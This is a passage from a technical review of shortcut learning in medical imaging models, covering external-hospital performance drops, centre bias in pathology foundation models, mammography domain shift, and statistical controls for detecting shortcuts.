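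How a dataset was assembled gives some indication of whether it contains shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek advised that every participating institution should contribute both positive and negative cases (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one named cue. In these tests, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect.

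### Separating the causes of a fall

A model's accuracy can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, whose period ended almost a year later.

The table lists five possible causes of a fall on an external set, with a comparison that isolates each.

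| Possible cause | Comparison | Result if this is the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Adjust the probabilities to the new prevalence | The probabilities become correct, and the AUC was never affected |
| Severity | Compare patients with equally severe disease | The fall disappears |
| Acquisition | Image the same patients on both machines | The same fall occurs between the two machines |
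| Annotation | Have one reader relabel cases from both hospitals | The fall disappears |
| Shortcut | Change only how often the cue accompanies the disease | Accuracy falls as the link weakens or reverses |

**Prevalence.** If only the prevalence changes, from π₁ to π₂, developers can correct a well-calibrated model by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by

[π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)].

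Between Mount Sinai and Indiana, this factor is about 1/50, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% would have a corrected risk of about 2%. The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't change the AUC.

For the same reason, a model can keep its AUC while all its probabilities are wrong. Zech and colleagues reported calibration slopes, which compare how quickly observed and predicted risks rise and should be close to 1. The Mount Sinai network had a slope of 0.047 at NIH, meaning it greatly exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. The NIH network greatly understated those differences at Mount Sinai, where its slope was 10.4.

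Only 1.1% of the Mount Sinai network's positive results were correct in Indiana, compared with 48.2% at Mount Sinai. A doctor would notice that drop, although the AUC had not fallen significantly. The researchers chose a separate cutoff for each test set so that the network detected at least 95% of pneumonias. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Mount Sinai values, the share of correct positives in Indiana would still have been only 1.7%, so nearly all of the drop came from the lower prevalence of pneumonia there. Specificity did fall, from 43% to 9%, but the Indiana cutoff depended on the second-lowest score among 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

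**Severity.** Suppose a model detects 95% of severe pneumonias and 65% of mild ones at every hospital. Its overall sensitivity will be 89% at a hospital where 80% of cases are severe and 74% at one where 30% are. Comparing the hospitals within each severity grade would show no difference. Designers need to grade severity the same way at both hospitals, without looking at the model's scores. The mix of patients without pneumonia matters too, because a healthy outpatient is easier to tell from a pneumonia patient than an inpatient with heart failure is.

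**Annotation.** Wrong labels lower the measured AUC even if the model's answers are just as good as before. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong and β the share of negative labels that are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the model's scores within each true class, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) · (true AUC − 0.5).

Label errors can lower the measured AUC even when the model performs equally well at both hospitals. For example, if 25% of positive labels and 5% of negative labels are wrong, and the errors are random within each true class, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.78. To check whether labels explain a drop in AUC at the new hospital, the same reader or panel can relabel a random sample of images from both hospitals without knowing each image's source or the model's prediction.

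DeGrave and colleagues made a partial check of this kind. The Spanish collection labelled patients by laboratory tests, and COVID-19 does not always show on an X-ray. By the formula, label errors alone could have lowered an AUC of 0.99 to 0.76 if α and β totalled 0.47, which is conceivable if many infected patients had clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The gap remained, so this difference in labels was not the main cause. However, they relied on the radiologists' existing notes rather than having one reader reassess both datasets.

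Imaging the same patients on two machines changes the image acquisition while keeping the patients' disease and labels the same. This is easy for tissue samples, because a laboratory can scan one slide on several scanners, but a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. Comparing different machines within a hospital is only a rough substitute. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and Zech and colleagues trained a network that told the two departments' portable X-rays apart without error. The prevalence of pneumonia was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so the machine was also a cue to the diagnosis.

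The five training sets with different prevalences at NIH and Mount Sinai are an example of the table's comparison for shortcuts. Ruling out the other four causes is weaker evidence of a shortcut, partly because the list of causes is incomplete. Luu and Tuchinov attribute failures on new brain MRI datasets to models encoding the same content differently in each dataset, which need not involve a misleading cue.

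When several causes act together, designers can apply the comparisons in sequence to the same external set and report how much of the drop in performance remains after each. The amount they attribute to each cause may depend on the order.

### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Stains and scanners differ between laboratories, which can visibly change the images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same kind of tissue from two Dutch hospitals, and the images from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

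de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten foundation models encode the medical centre. They took 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five centres and, for each image, found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

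with both counts added up over all images. If 30 of an image's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, that image alone would give an index of 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier trained on its features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

De Jong and colleagues also examined whether the centre influenced errors. They classified each image by the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This links the centre information in the features to classification errors, but the study did not test the models on a centre missing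 from the training data.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, covers 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models tested on PathoROB had robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust. Combining stain colour standardisation with feature correction did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the robustness score of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with many reaching about 0.9.

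Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers use the centre when it predicts the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on the frozen features of six foundation models for four cancer tasks, each with slides from two centres. They strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in five steps, from none to a maximum, while keeping the number of training slides fixed. The test set had no such link. Balanced accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, and the fall was substantial for most combinations of model and task. Two models pretrained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, were robust on one breast cancer task. The test slides came from the same two centres as the training slides, so an unfamiliar scanner can't explain the fall.

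ComBat, a statistical method that removes average differences between centres, was then applied to the features. The overall score, which is the average balanced accuracy across the five steps, fell in 34 of 48 combinations and rose in 14.

### The Camelyon17 benchmark

Camelyon17 tests models on images from a hospital that supplied no training images. The images show lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and a model must decide whether a small patch contains tumour. Li and colleagues compared a standard and a generative classifier on this dataset. The generative classifier did better at the new hospital, but both scored well below their i.i.d. results.

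Li and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, so their results don't show how the large pathology foundation models would perform. PathoROB includes Camelyon images, and the largest gains in the 2026 fine-tuning study were on those images. But a robustness index describes which images have similar features, so it can't be converted into an accuracy at the held-out hospital or ranked against the results of Li and colleagues.

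A drop in performance on Camelyon17 also doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on a shortcut. If tumour patches are equally common at each training hospital, recognising the hospital doesn't help the model predict the label, and the drop is more likely to come from unfamiliar stains and scanners. A single held-out hospital can't show how much results vary between new hospitals. A model may do well there only because the hospital's stain resembles one in its training data.

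### Mammography on twelve other datasets

Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used many more external sets in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*. They froze 15 foundation models and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's features for three tasks. The training data came from Vietnam for BI-RADS (a radiologist's grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks), from the United States for breast density and from Australia for cancer. They tested the probes on the training datasets of the other tasks and on twelve other datasets where these had suitable labels.

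| Task | Average change in AUC on external sets | Correlation between i.i.d. and external rankings | Best average external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS | −0.092 | 0.89 | 0.688 (Mammo-FM) |
| Breast density | −0.092 | 0.76 | 0.865 (MaMA) |
| Cancer | +0.017 | 0.61 | 0.718 (MaMA) |

The slight rise for cancer doesn't show that cancer detection transfers well. In the Vietnamese dataset, the researchers derived cancer labels from the BI-RADS grades, counting grades 1 and 2 as healthy and 5 as cancer. Leaving out the doubtful cases in between makes the task easier. The i.i.d. test also included only 44 examinations with cancer, so an AUC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Nguyen and colleagues call these results noisy and point to differences in the labels.

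Pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee good transfer. DINOv3, trained only on everyday images, had external AUCs of 0.635 for BI-RADS and 0.677 for cancer. After further pretraining on American mammograms, these AUCs fell to 0.601 and 0.626, while the AUC for density rose only from 0.848 to 0.853. The two strongest models, Mammo-FM and MaMA, were trained on mammograms paired with text.

Mammo-FM had a higher average score than MaMA on BI-RADS because of two unusual datasets, one of scanned film and one of mammograms taken with a contrast agent. The models performed similarly on the other three datasets, so a hospital with ordinary digital mammograms would learn little from the average about which model to choose.

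The researchers also mapped the features of five models, including the two strongest, and in all five could still see which dataset an image came from. A model can therefore encode an image's source and still do comparatively well elsewhere.

The F1 score depends on prevalence, so it can change between test sets even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.44 when the prevalence drops from 50% to 10%. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) reports that F1 scores for diagnosis dropped by up to 50% on other datasets and suggests that the classifiers had overfitted to features of their own dataset. But cancer was present in 4% of examinations in the Australian dataset and 74% in a Chinese one, so differences in prevalence may explain part of the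 drop.

An external test set may also overlap with a model's pretraining data. Some of the 15 models had seen unlabelled images from the American, Vietnamese or Australian datasets during pretraining, and Nguyen and colleagues say this may have had a small effect on the results. Designers testing a foundation model therefore have to check its pretraining data as well as the data used to train the classifier.

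## Controls that show whether a shortcut caused the failure

An external test can show that a model fails at a new hospital, and a probe can show that the model's features encode which hospital an image came from. Even together, these findings don't prove that the model failed because it relied on hospital cues. The model may never use those cues, and it may have failed for another reason.

### Simple explanations and blind baselines

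In 1903, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler process explains its behaviour. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart by sight, for example, were using smell. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule to neural networks. Under their version, researchers shouldn't conclude that a network recognises a disease if a shortcut would explain its high score equally well. The rule requires anyone who claims that the network recognises the disease to provide evidence, but it doesn't show that the network used the shortcut.

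Their second recommendation is to try baselines that can't use the intended features. If such a baseline does surprisingly well, the dataset contains other information that predicts the right answer. For instance, models have answered questions about a film without seeing it. For medical images, the baseline can be a rule that uses only the hospital, a classifier that receives only age and sex, or a network trained on images with the relevant organ masked.

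A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a dementia model has an AUC of 0.88, and a baseline that makes the best possible use of age, sex and site has an AUC of 0.85. The model may have learned little besides these three variables, or it may have learned signs in the brain that predict dementia about as well. Designers can compare patients with and without dementia who have the same baseline score. A model that uses only the three variables would have an AUC of 0.5 in this comparison, so a model with a higher AUC must be using something else in the image, although it may use the three variables too.

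Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. They reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail.

### Encoding a cue and using it

Suppose the last layer of a network has two features. One measures fluid around the lungs, and the other measures brightness, which identifies the scanner. If the network multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0 to reach its diagnosis, changing the scanner will not alter the result, but it will if the second weight is 1 instead. A probe that predicts the scanner from the two features will be equally accurate in both cases, because its accuracy does not depend on how the network weights them.

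Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays, using either balanced data or data in which sex predicted the diagnosis 99.5% of the time. On a balanced test set, one network trained on the skewed data was right for only 26% of patients in the combination of sex and diagnosis where it did worst. The network trained on balanced data did much better, but probes recovered sex from the two networks almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91. With a second architecture, the AUCs were further apart, at 0.88 and 0.76, so removing a shortcut can reduce how strongly a network encodes sex. But a developer who knew only that a probe had reached an AUC of 0.91 could not have told whether the network was trained on skewed or balanced data.

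Encoding also does not reliably predict some other harms. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) studied a privacy risk in three chest X-ray foundation models, all of which encoded age, race and sex. On CheXpert, how strongly a model encoded a patient's characteristics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to leakage, and none of the 72 correlations exceeded 0.035 in absolute value. The model that encoded the most also leaked the most, but with only three models this could easily be a coincidence.

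### Probing an untrained model and the raw image

A high probe score can also mislead researchers about where the information came from. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, an August 2026 preprint by independent researcher Saman Rahbar, lists three possible sources. Pretraining may have taught the model to represent the attribute, the architecture may preserve the attribute without any training, or the attribute may already be easy to detect in the raw image. To distinguish them, researchers can repeat the probe on a copy of the model with random weights and on the raw image.

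Earlier researchers had already trained a classifier to tell 17 brain datasets apart, so it was known that a brain scan's origin can be identified from the image. Rahbar added the two controls. The scans came from two collections from autism studies, ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II. The ABIDE-I data covered 546 people at six sites, and the main comparison for ABIDE-II used six different sites. The three models all used the SwinUNETR architecture. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, another was pretrained on CT scans, and the third had random weights. At each of five depths, Rahbar trained a logistic regression classifier on the features of 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%.

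The score corrects balanced accuracy for chance:

*d* = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)),

where *K* is the number of categories. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%, while for sex, a score of 0.33 means only about 67%. For age, which is a number, Rahbar reported *R*², the share of the variation that the probe explains.

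The table shows results from the deepest layer. The "best other" columns give the highest score for sex, diagnosis or age.

| Input to the probe | Site, ABIDE-I | Best other, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Best other, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Model pretrained on CT | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Untrained model | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
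| Raw image, 12 × 12 × 12 points | 0.95 | 0.33 (sex) | not tested | not tested |

The untrained model predicted site as well as the pretrained ones did. So did the raw image, shrunk to 1,728 brightness values, although that result comes from a single split of 331 people. Untrained networks of two other architectures scored 0.92 and 0.99 on average. The site signal was therefore already in the scans and did not depend on pretraining. Developers who want to get rid of it have to remove it deliberately, whereas cleaner pretraining data might have been enough if pretraining had added it.

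Differences in who was scanned explained little of the result. After Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, the site scores in the deep layers kept at least 95% of their value. Using images with 4.6 times as many points made almost no difference either.

The main results are averages over 50 random splits into training and test groups, and the preprint shows why one split is not enough. In 30 comparisons, Rahbar tested each pretrained model against the untrained one on sex, age and diagnosis at all five depths. On one split, the pretrained model scored higher by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. The largest gap was for diagnosis, where the brain-pretrained model scored 0.241 and the untrained one 0.084. Over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023. The pretrained model scored higher by at least 0.05 in only one comparison, while the untrained model did so in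 nine.

An accidental gap this large is not surprising, because a test group contains about 164 people. If the two diagnostic classes are about equal in size, a score near 0.1 has a margin of error of about 0.15.

Rahbar also measured brain activity with functional MRI in the same collection, and site was again the easiest attribute to predict (0.81). Age came closer than it had in the anatomical scans, with an *R*² of 0.51. Five layers of random weights reduced the site score to 0.36 and removed nearly all the age information. This part of the study had no pretrained model, so it can't show whether pretraining adds site information for functional MRI.

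Rahbar states several other limits. Both pretrained models belong to one family, and both collections come from autism research. People at different sites may also have differed in unrecorded ways, such as how much they moved during the scan. All the models predicted the clinical attributes weakly, so the comparison might have missed a real benefit of pretraining. The diagnosis probes were also trained and tested on the same sites. Since this is a single-author preprint, an independent replication would be valuable, and Rahbar has released the code for it. The finding about site is still fairly secure, because it recurred at six new sites and, with untrained networks, in three architectures. It concerns only encoding and doesn't show that any diagnostic model uses site.

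Software that searches a model's features for shortcuts needs a similar control. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detectors on artificial features with a controlled difference between two groups. When there was no difference, three detectors raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but would miss a weak cue of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five detectors flagged. On real CheXpert features, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged sex. Excluding the three unreliable detectors, three to five of the remaining ten did.

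These counts are also mostly evidence that the features encode an attribute. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features once the diagnosis is known. That definition would include the brightness feature, even though the network multiplies it by zero.

### Erasing the cue from the features

Researchers can test whether a model uses a cue by removing it from the features and seeing what changes. Rahbar did this for site by repeatedly training a linear site classifier and deleting the feature directions the classifier used. The site score fell from 0.94 to 0.07. On sites left out of training, balanced accuracy for predicting sex rose from 0.580 to 0.626, but the gain was not significant.

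The result was more striking for outlining brain regions. Rahbar trained a decoder, which turns features into outlines, on scans from two sites. It reached a Dice score of 0.84 at other sites, so the strong site signal had not prevented it from working there. (The reference outlines came from software designed to handle scanner differences, so 0.84 is not an absolute measure of accuracy.) Deleting the site directions at all five depths reduced the overall score to 0.18, and the score for one region, the hippocampus, fell from 0.83 to almost zero. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered the overall score only to 0.83.

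Rahbar argues that the directions that carry site also carry anatomy, so deleting them destroys both. The decoder may therefore have failed without depending on site. Deleting random directions controls for the amount of information removed, but not for this overlap.

Erasure can also miss a shortcut, so a stable score after erasure is weak evidence that a model ignores the cue. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encoded sex from their skewed networks, classification performance did not change, even though the same networks had failed badly in some groups. Perhaps the networks also encoded sex in other directions.

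### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown and colleagues avoid some of these problems by varying how strongly a model encodes age and checking whether the differences in its error rates across ages grow or shrink. They apply this test to pleural effusion.

1. Train an ordinary model, freeze its features and train a linear predictor of age on them. The average error measures the encoding. It was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 for a network trained specifically to predict age.
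2. Add a second output that predicts age from the same features, and retrain the whole network. Multiply the training signal from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age information out of them.
3. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starts each, and measure the encoding in every model as in the first step.
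4. Measure each model's AUC and how unevenly it treats different ages.
5. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unevenness in the rest.

The measure of unevenness, called separation, comes from two logistic regressions of the model's yes-or-no answer on age, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. If the slopes are β₁ and β₀, then

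*s* = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2,

and over ten years of age the odds of a "yes" change by a factor of roughly *e*^(10*s*). A value of zero means that neither sensitivity nor the false alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age.

The fifth step needs a minimum AUC because a model that answered at random would have a separation of zero. Without the cutoff, damaging the model could make it look fairer. Brown and colleagues call their choice of 0.8 arbitrary.

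The correlation was strongest when the researchers artificially widened the age gap between patients with and without effusion. In the original data, making the model encode more age information than usual hardly changed the AUC. Making it encode less made it slightly fairer but less accurate. In the data with the wider gap, making the model encode less age information roughly halved the separation and slightly lowered the AUC.

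The same experiments provide the best direct comparison of encoding age with using it. Brown and colleagues picked out models that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so a probe for age would have given them similar scores. The 24 models trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, which changes the odds by less than 2% per decade of age. The average for the 43 trained on the data with the wider gap was 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

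In another dataset, the test showed that models used race as a shortcut when detecting an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly had less equal error rates (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut had not made the original more accurate.

The test did not find a shortcut for acne, but the ordinary models still performed very unevenly across ages, with separations between 0.058 and 0.076, and were much less sensitive in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that, besides acne looking different in older people, some groups may have had too few examples or poorer labels or images. Developers would need better data to fix these problems, and removing age from the features would not help.

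The acne models may have a weak shortcut that the test could not confirm. Their correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), in the direction that a shortcut would produce. This is only slightly below the correlation of 0.22 (p = 0.02) in the original effusion data, which Brown and colleagues count as showing a shortcut. Even a positive result does not show that the shortcut explains the whole failure, because a model can use a shortcut and also fail for other reasons.

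The test also has practical limits. Its 125 networks are not the finished product, so its result applies to the way the model is trained. It detects a shortcut but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It needs the attribute recorded for every patient, and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. The chosen factors must also produce a wide range of encoding. In simulations, Brown and colleagues found that random differences between training runs could change the encoding considerably, so testers should check that the factors control it.

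### Heat maps and attribution scores

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image influenced the model's answer. Researchers usually display these estimates as a heat map over the image. Unlike a probe, a heat map can show where in the image a cue is, so it is useful for finding a cue that nobody suspected, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray.

*RoentMod* (2025) notes that heat maps have revealed visible shortcuts in medical models, but that experts have to review large numbers of maps. It also cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the model's weights. Such a map reflects edges and other features of the image more than anything the model has learned. Randomising the weights is therefore a useful control, and a map that barely changes when this is done should not count as evidence about the model.

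Even an accurate heat map shows only where the model found its evidence. A chest drain crosses the lung, so a map that highlights the lung could mean that the model detected the collapsed lung or the drain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) presents a harder case. Its network did better on scans with the skull removed, and the study concludes that this preprocessing steered the network towards artificially introduced cues to brain volume. Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the brain, so a heat map that highlights the brain's edge can't show whether the network measured the shrinkage or the way the software cut the image.

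Some cues are also invisible to people, who can't recognise a patient's sex reliably from a brain scan. Achara and colleagues therefore replaced visual inspection with a statistical comparison, which they call OSCAR. It needs three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as sex. For each network, they divide every heat map into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and take each region's median rank across all the test images. They then calculate

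ρ = corr(*e*_test, *e*_sex),

where *e*_test and *e*_sex are what remains of the two networks' rankings after a linear regression on the baseline's ranking. A high value means that the tested network departs from the baseline by favouring the regions that are useful for recognising sex. The regression avoids the built-in correlation that affected the subtraction in their earlier study of Alzheimer's scans.

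For networks trained on heavily skewed data, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 on chest X-rays and 0.89 on Alzheimer's scans. On X-rays, it fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The results of the probes for sex changed much less with one of the two architectures, so the method tracked the shortcut better than the probes did. The Alzheimer's result comes from an extreme case, in which the skewed training data included only two women with the disease and four healthy men.

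The significance tests can make a chance correlation look significant because they shuffle the regions at random, as if each were independent, although neighbouring regions of a heat map tend to have similar scores. Pooling heat maps across a dataset also assumes that a shortcut affects the same places in every image, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out. This may be roughly true for sex in X-rays, but not for a drain, which can enter from either side.

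To test whether the regions they identified mattered, Achara and colleagues also reduced those regions' influence on the network's predictions. In photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% for one network. Maps with their values moved to the wrong places gave no such improvement on average. On chest X-rays, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% for another. The researchers suggest this is because effusions appear in different places in different patients. The evidence that the maps locate the shortcut is much weaker for X-rays than for faces.

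### Following a cue through the layers

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts at different depths in the network instead of different places in the image. MedCLIP is pretrained on medical images and text. The researchers froze its image encoder, attached 17 linear probes at successive depths, and trained each to diagnose disease. They then plotted each probe's confidence, meaning how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. Boland and colleagues had found that artificial cues in one spot raised confidence in late layers, while noise across the whole image raised it in earlier layers.

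For collapsed lungs, confidence rose sharply for diseased patients from the 13th of 16 blocks onwards. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with the model using chest drains as a shortcut. But confidence also rose for patients without drains, and signs of the disease might also emerge late. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for an earlier network on the same X-ray collection.

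Errors in the drain labels make this gap hard to interpret. For patients without a collapsed lung, the labels came from another network. The researchers examined five images by eye and found that three labelled as having no drain did contain one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if they had been chosen at random, the rate could be anywhere between 15% and 95%.

In a Spanish dataset, the suspected cue was the X-ray machine. Collapsed lungs were about eight times as common in training images from one manufacturer's machines as in those from the other's, and confidence rose early, as it had with Boland and colleagues' noise. But the test set had only four collapsed lungs from the second manufacturer, and its images also had an "R" marker in the corner, a cue in one spot. The rarity of the disease could also explain the confidence, since a probe that ignored the image and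 gave everybody the average risk of 0.4% would have a confidence of 0.496, close to the maximum. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the curves aren't enough to identify which kind of shortcut is involved. A more direct test would be to swap the markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did for COVID-19, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

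## Why brain scans are harder to test than photographs

The most convincing tests for a shortcut change only one thing. Researchers have built large benchmarks this way using photographs of everyday objects, and Geirhos and colleagues list several as encouraging examples. Designers of brain-imaging tests can copy only parts of these benchmarks because they depend on labels that anyone can check and objects that a photographer can put anywhere.

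### Four tests made from photographs

ObjectNet is the closest of these benchmarks to a controlled experiment. Ordinary photo collections mostly show chairs upright and in the usual rooms, so a network can use the room as a cue. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) therefore built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects at home under randomly chosen conditions. An app told each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 ways to turn the object and which of three angles to photograph it from. Each object took about a minute and a half. Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers checked every one by eye and kept 50,000.

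Random choice breaks the link between object and room, as in a balanced test set, so a rule based only on the room can do no better than chance on the 313 kinds of object. Other links remain. For example, workers held some objects in their hands more often than others, and certain kinds of object tend to have particular colours.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 that were trained on ImageNet. On the 113 object classes that the two datasets share, the networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

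Part of that drop had another cause. Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, noted that ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects, while ImageNet's often show one. He drew a box around the right object in 18,574 photographs and ran networks on the boxes alone. They scored 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs, and for bananas the score rose from 27% to 70%. The gain was only about 10 to 15 points over the scores Barbu and colleagues had published, because his code gave lower scores than theirs on whole photographs. Even on his most generous assumption, a gap of at least 15 points remained. Clutter had changed along with room, angle and rotation, and one researcher could discover and measure this by drawing boxes on the photographs.

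The other three benchmarks use existing photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to standard test images, and networks often changed their answers although people could still see the object. ImageNet-A collects unaltered photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. On texture-shape conflict images, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, networks mostly relied on texture. Researchers can show people the same images and compare their answers with the networks'.

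These first results cover models from 2020 or earlier and are weak evidence about the limits of current ones. ImageNet-A, for instance, guaranteed failure only for the models used to choose its images. Newer models may also have trained on the test photographs, which have been public for years. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around each ObjectNet image so that developers could find copies in their training data. A high score from a recent model is good evidence only if someone has checked its training data for the test images.

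The table shows where each method runs into trouble with brain scans.

| Benchmark | What its designers must be able to do | Problem with brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Put any object in any setting | Nobody can give a person a disease |
| ImageNet-C | Damage an image without changing the right answer | Mild damage can hide a faint sign of disease |
| ImageNet-A | Confirm by eye that the model was wrong and the label right | The scan often can't settle who was right |
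| Texture-shape conflict | Combine parts of two objects and still know the answer | Nobody knows the diagnosis of a brain with one person's outline and another's tissue |

### Checking a chair and checking a diagnosis

Borji found some wrong labels in ObjectNet, including those for a pillow, a skirt and a tray, just by looking at the photographs. Nobody can confirm Alzheimer's disease by looking at an ordinary MRI scan. Doctors diagnose it from symptoms, memory tests and whatever scans and laboratory results they have. The usual standard for checking a diagnosis is an examination of the brain after death, in which pathologists look for plaques and tangles, two kinds of abnormal protein deposit.

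*Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Beach, Monsell and colleagues) compared doctors' diagnoses with brain pathology in 919 people with dementia, using 2005 to 2010 records from specialist American centres. The doctors' sensitivity for Alzheimer's ranged from 70.9% to 87.3% and their specificity from 44.3% to 70.8%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined the diagnosis and the pathology. In 25 earlier studies, the median sensitivity was 87% and the median specificity was 58%.

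The following counts use one pair of definitions, in which the doctors' label is "probable Alzheimer's disease" and the pathology is at least moderately dense plaques together with intermediate- or late-stage tangles.

| | Labelled probable Alzheimer's | Not labelled so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology present | 438 | 180 | 618 |
| Pathology absent or too slight | 88 | 213 | 301 |
| Total | 526 | 393 | 919 |

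Imagine a model that detects this pathology perfectly. Its answer agrees with the doctors' label for 438 + 213 = 651 patients, so a test that uses the label gives it an accuracy of 71%. Its measured sensitivity is 438 / 526 = 83%, its measured specificity is 213 / 393 = 54%, and its balanced accuracy is therefore 69%. The formula for label errors from the tests at other hospitals gives the same ceiling for the AUC, with α = 88 / 526 and β = 180 / 393:

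0.5 + (1 − 0.167 − 0.458) × 0.5 = 0.69.

A model can score higher than this only by repeating the doctors' mistakes. If it matched the label for 85% of these patients (781 people), the doctors would have misdiagnosed at least 130 of those 781. A model that relied on age could repeat such mistakes. The 271 people whom doctors judged not to have Alzheimer's disease were on average about eight years younger than those labeled "probable", but 107 of the 271 had the pathology. A model might also repeat a doctor's mistake for a better reason, because both relied on real brain shrinkage that another disease had caused.

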